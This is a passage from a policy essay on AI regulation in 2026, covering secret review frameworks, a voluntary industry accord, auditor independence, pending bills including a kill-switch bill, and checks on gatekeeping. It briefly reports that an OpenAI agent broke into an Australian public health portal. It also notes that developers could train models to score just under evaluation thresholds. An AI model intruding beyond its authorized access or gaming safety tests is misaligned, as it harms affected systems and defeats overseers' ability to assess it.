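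Others in the AI industry fund the opposite policy. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants lighter regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump. Direct lobbying costs much less. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on it in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, according to federal disclosures. AI companies on both sides of the debate can afford political influence that is beyond the budget of a rural hospital.

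Governments also own parts of the industry. The United States took about 10% of the chip maker Intel in August 2025. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund co-led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026, and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A government that owns shares in a company loses money when it restricts that company and may gain when it restricts a rival. But a stake can also give taxpayers a return on technology they helped to fund, and neither Singapore nor Abu Dhabi decides when Anthropic may release a model.

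Donations, meetings and shareholdings show only that a company could have influenced a rule. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), argue that anyone who alleges capture should explain what rule would have served the public, show that the actual rule moved away from it towards the industry's interests, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused the change. The table lists what an outsider could look for when applying this test.

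| Evidence | Ordinary consultation | Capture |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the draft | Anyone the rule affects can comment | Only favoured companies see it |
| How the draft changes | Officials accept some requests and refuse others, with reasons | Changes keep favouring the same companies, against officials' earlier judgement |
| Who bears the cost | The burden roughly matches the danger | Outsiders face burdens that add little safety |
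| What officials explain | They publish the rule and their reasons | They keep both secret |

### Who saw the August framework

The White House's August preview of its framework for reviewing new models generally left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) names Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the companies that attended meetings on 3 and 4 August. It is a post on a personal blog, but its list is consistent with the other reports.

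In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. They argued that keeping it secret entrenches the biggest developers while everyone else has to work without knowing what it says.

The choice of companies looks less suspicious given that the framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, which gave officials less reason to consult the people who make them. A small developer with a closed model has a stronger complaint. Its next model might be good enough to count as a covered frontier model, and it can't build a suitable testing site or plan a launch around rules it has never read. Hospitals and banks that want early access also have an interest in the rules.

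Officials cut the review period in the draft order from 90 days to 30, which favoured the companies. But the scheme is voluntary, and a 90-day review would have protected nobody if every developer had refused it, so a conscientious official might have made the same change.

The capture theory is weakest at explaining who bears the burden. As far as outsiders know, it falls on a few leading closed developers and not on their open-weight competitors. The government also forced Anthropic, one of the companies it later consulted, to withdraw two models in June. A captured regulator would be unlikely to do that. A government that used its power to reward friends and punish enemies might, as the Chokepoint State thesis suggests, but then the companies would be serving the officials more than the other way around.

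The evidence from 2026 therefore shows privileged access and unexplained decisions, but not that the companies influenced a particular rule against the public interest. Outsiders can't check for this while the text is secret.

### What secrecy takes away

Several senators wrote to the administration in the summer to ask for information about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress. They need to see the text to judge whether it goes too far or leaves something out. A company that officials have turned down needs to know the criteria to argue that it meets them.

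The executive order has the developer and the government choose a restricted model's partners together, which makes it hard for voters to know whom to hold responsible. Suppose criminals shut down a hospital through a flaw that the model could have found months earlier. The developer says it would have served the hospital if officials had agreed, while officials say the developer chose the partners. Both statements could be partly true, so voters can't tell whether to blame the president or stop buying from the developer.

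There is a good case for keeping some of the framework secret. The order classifies the government's hacking tests. If officials published the threshold, a developer could train a model to score just below it, and a hostile state could learn which attack methods American agencies look for. Unreleased models also contain trade secrets, and companies would be reluctant to take part if those leaked.

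These reasons justify hiding the test questions and perhaps the pass mark, but not how a hospital applies to become a trusted partner, how long its application should take or who hears its complaint. The US tax authority publishes the tax rules but not the formula it uses to pick returns for audit, and the White House could divide its framework the same way. Congress's intelligence committees could examine the secret part. That would give some legislators a check on the scheme, although they couldn't tell voters what they found.

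American law already has a procedure for consulting fairly. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency making a binding rule must normally publish a proposal, let anyone comment and explain its final decision. The framework is voluntary, so this requirement doesn't apply. Officials could follow the procedure anyway, though it would take several months.

### The "morally binding" accord

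On 29 September, three weeks after the coalition's letter became public, President Trump signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. Microsoft's chief executive attended the lunch but did not sign. The White House published the commitments, which it had not done for its previous agreement with the industry.

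Under the accord, each company is to monitor its models with "robust internal controls", make a team responsible for preventing unintended intrusions into other people's systems, hire an "independent external auditor", and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The text adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

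Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke it but didn't say what they would be. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the auditors' reports. A board could therefore read that its company's controls had failed and tell nobody outside.

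The companies' recent record makes that a serious objection. OpenAI learned in August that one of its AI agents had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system in June. As Görgen recounts, it told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox, and days later it published a list of incidents that omitted the case.

The accord's defenders include Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who told reporters it was "a start," according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. Voluntary promises also take effect faster than laws, and Congress had no bill ready to pass.

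In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made safety commitments at the White House. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* said that the Biden administration would also pursue bipartisan legislation. Three years later, Congress still had not agreed on a federal law for frontier models.

In December the companies at least accepted deadlines, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By the end of the month, each was to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, each was to have minimum internal standards and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors would start work a month before the standards had to exist, and they have no deadline for finishing.

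The companies agreed on the dates with a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. One vice chair, Emil Michael, led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, and another, Scott Kupor, used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Their experience helps them understand the industry, but it also illustrates the problem that officials who know enough to supervise AI companies have often fought them or worked with their investors.

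Each company will choose and pay its own auditor. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, calls the accord's arrangements for outside assessment a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assessments and could profit from stricter rules, but good evidence supports her concern. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment in which a central fund paid the auditors instead, officials assigned them to factories at random, and a second team repeated some measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent checks found that 59% did. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant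 complied, and the plants polluted less.

AI companies could adopt a similar system without a new law by paying into a common fund that assigned the auditors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a joint body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which might run the fund. American nuclear companies set up a body like this in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island, and it is generally considered a success. But it had the backing of a federal regulator that could close reactors. Without such a regulator, three companies that supply much of the frontier market would write the rules for themselves and for competitors not represented on the body.

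Even a perfect audit under the accord would barely affect gatekeeping, because the four commitments cover whether models misbehave, not who gets a model, what customers pay or which subjects the model avoids.

### The bills in Congress

Two bills from July 2026 would replace some of these promises with law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would make large developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and submit to independent assessors. The government would license the assessors, which partly answers Desai.

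The bill's sponsors have tried to avoid burdening newcomers. Coverage depends on how much a company spends on AI research and development, so the rules would apply to what co-sponsor Scott Franklin calls, in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, a "handful of companies". This is a safeguard against capture because start-ups that spend less would not have to meet the bill's requirements.

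Other provisions would limit what the public learns. Assessment reports would go to a federal under secretary but be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. Licensed assessors would also have broad immunity from lawsuits over the harms they assess, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This immunity may persuade cautious firms to do the work, but it also removes one reason to do it carefully.

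*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would do little about favouritism. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A secret list that slowly ruined a hundred start-ups would not qualify, nor would a filter that stopped newspapers from reading leaked documents.

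The AI Kill Switch Act, which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the same day, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down in an emergency. The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order them to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). An article on the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's website (2026) puts the threshold for coverage at $500 million a year, which would exempt most start-ups.

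A government needs some way to stop an AI system that is breaking into hospitals, but people who fear gatekeepers would not want to give that power to a president who had quarrelled with an AI company. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the practical worry that businesses could suddenly lose a model they rely on. The kill-switch bill has one advantage over the June directive against Anthropic, which stretched export law to cover a chatbot's answers. Under the bill, Congress would decide openly when a shutdown is lawful. Congress could reduce the danger further by making each shutdown order expire after, say, 14 days unless a judge renewed it.

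Neither bill had much chance of passing quickly. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by September. Both bills will lapse if they don't become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

In separate Senate talks, negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were also pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By 29 September the wider talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).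 Trump announced the accord later that day.

Getting a federal AI law may require giving up state laws. The Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws, and an earlier House draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Complying with fifty sets of rules would be expensive, especially for small companies without lawyers in every state. However, states can act when the federal government won't, and a company that has captured one federal agency still has to deal with fifty legislatures. Replacing all state laws with a weak national standard would greatly benefit an industry that wanted to avoid regulation.

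### The power to contest a decision

The bills focus on disasters, but most victims of gatekeeping would suffer smaller harms, such as a rejected application or a closed account. Marciniak proposes a standard that suits these cases better. He argues that power over an important service is most dangerous when the people it affects can't understand a decision, negotiate the conditions, change providers or get a review. He calls the ability to do these things contestability and insists that it must work in practice, so a competing product is not enough if customers can't realistically move to it.

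Belo, the company whose employees all lost access to Claude, fared badly by this standard, but it could still use another company's model. An organisation missing from the list of trusted partners may not have that option, because the government also reviews other developers' most capable closed models. Such an organisation doesn't know the criteria, can bargain only if it has contacts, and has no clear way to get its exclusion reviewed.

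Contestability can't solve every problem. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that individual rights to transparency and redress miss harms that affect society as a whole. If a model leaves the same scandal out of a million answers, few users know they have missed anything, and no single user has lost enough to complain. The paper proposes checks and balances, modelled on the separation of powers, among people, governments, companies and the most capable AI systems, which it treats as a separate centre of power. Treating AI systems this way fits the gatekeeping scenario badly, because in that scenario they do what their operators want. But the paper is right to object to relying on individual complaints, which is a reason for auditors and journalists to test models even when nobody has complained.

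### Which check weakens which condition

The gatekeeping scenario needs all four of its conditions, so a check can work by breaking any one of them.

| Check | Condition it weakens | Main cost or objection |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Selective control | Developers may learn to game the tests |
| Judicial review | Failure to correct abuse | Courts are slow and defer on national security |
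| Public record of official requests | State pressure on firms | Some requests concern real secrets |
| FRONTIER Act | Failure to correct abuse | It covers catastrophes, not favouritism |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None directly | It gives the state a new power over providers |
| Antitrust and interoperability rules | Lack of substitutes | Cases take years, and officials may use them as threats |
| Buying from several providers | Lack of substitutes | One government can restrict them all |
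| Public computing | Lack of substitutes, failure to correct abuse | It is expensive, and officials decide who gets it |
| Open weights | Lack of substitutes, state pressure on firms | Nobody can recall a dangerous model |

Publishing the criteria for early access would be the easiest of these, since the government would give up only a little flexibility. It would also make judicial review more effective, because courts need a standard to judge decisions by. Courts can't be the only protection, though, because they can be slow, as the D.C. Circuit was in Anthropic's case. Congress could set deadlines for cases about access to models, as it has for some election disputes, and let judges read secret evidence in private.

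Informal pressure produces no formal decision to review, so it needs a different remedy. Google has published counts of government requests for its users' data since 2010. AI developers could publish a similar record of every official request to delay a model, exclude a customer or change an answer. They could withhold the details of sensitive requests for a year but still publish the number. Officials would probably make fewer improper requests if they expected them to become public. A company that wanted the government's goodwill might leave some requests out, so Congress would have to require officials to keep a matching record.

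Antitrust law could stop a developer from buying its last serious rival, or a cloud company from favouring its own models. It can't reach the parts of the supply chain in foreign or state hands, but governments could build alternatives to some of those. Akimitsu found that for every mineral with reported reserves, the reserves are less concentrated than the refining, so the bottleneck comes from where countries have built refineries. New refineries need subsidies, however, which give companies another reason to lobby officials. Antitrust has a similar weakness, because a government that can approve a merger can also ask for something in return.

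Interoperability rules make it easier to leave a provider. Marciniak warns that a right to take your data elsewhere is of little use without compatible formats and an affordable transfer. He proposes that public bodies require documented interfaces, exportable records, access for independent auditors and a credible exit plan in every AI contract, and refuse any system they can't supervise or replace. These terms would raise the price, and a small town might have to pay for exit provisions it never used. But public bodies are large customers, and providers that built these features for them could offer the same features to everyone.

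Buying from several providers protects a customer from a dispute with one of them, but gives much less protection against a government order. Suppose each provider has a 5% chance of cutting off a customer in a given year, independently of the others, and there is a 2% chance that the government orders all of them to do so. A customer with one provider has about a 6.9% chance of losing access. A second provider reduces this to about 2.2%, and a third only to 2.0%. Rather than add a third provider under the same government, the customer would do better to choose one in another country or keep an open-weight model on its own computers. It should also check that its first two providers don't rent the same data centre.

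Public computing would help people who can't pay for any of this. In January 2023 a US government task force proposed a national resource for AI researchers that would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. That is 0.4% of what Anthropic has committed to spend annually on computing and infrastructure. A programme of this size would be too small to train a rival to Claude, but it could help expose abuse by checking companies' claims and testing hosted models for censorship and hidden slant. It could also run open-weight models. Officials or professors would still decide who got time on the machines, but they could publish their criteria and choose among good proposals by lottery, as some research funders already do. Konwinski's research commons, with money from several sources, would be harder for one government to control but would have to keep raising money from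 donors.

Open weights weaken the gatekeepers' control more than any other measure here, because users with their own copies don't need to negotiate with the provider or appeal against its decisions. But criminals get copies too, and Moonshot's attempt to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking left most of that ability intact.

Developers could reduce the danger by waiting to release a model's weights until defenders had used a closed model of similar ability to find and fix the worst flaws. Open-weight models already trail the best public closed ones by about three months, which may be long enough to protect an up-to-date browser. A water utility that needs two years to replace its control software would want a much longer delay, and during that time everyone else would depend on whoever controlled the closed model.
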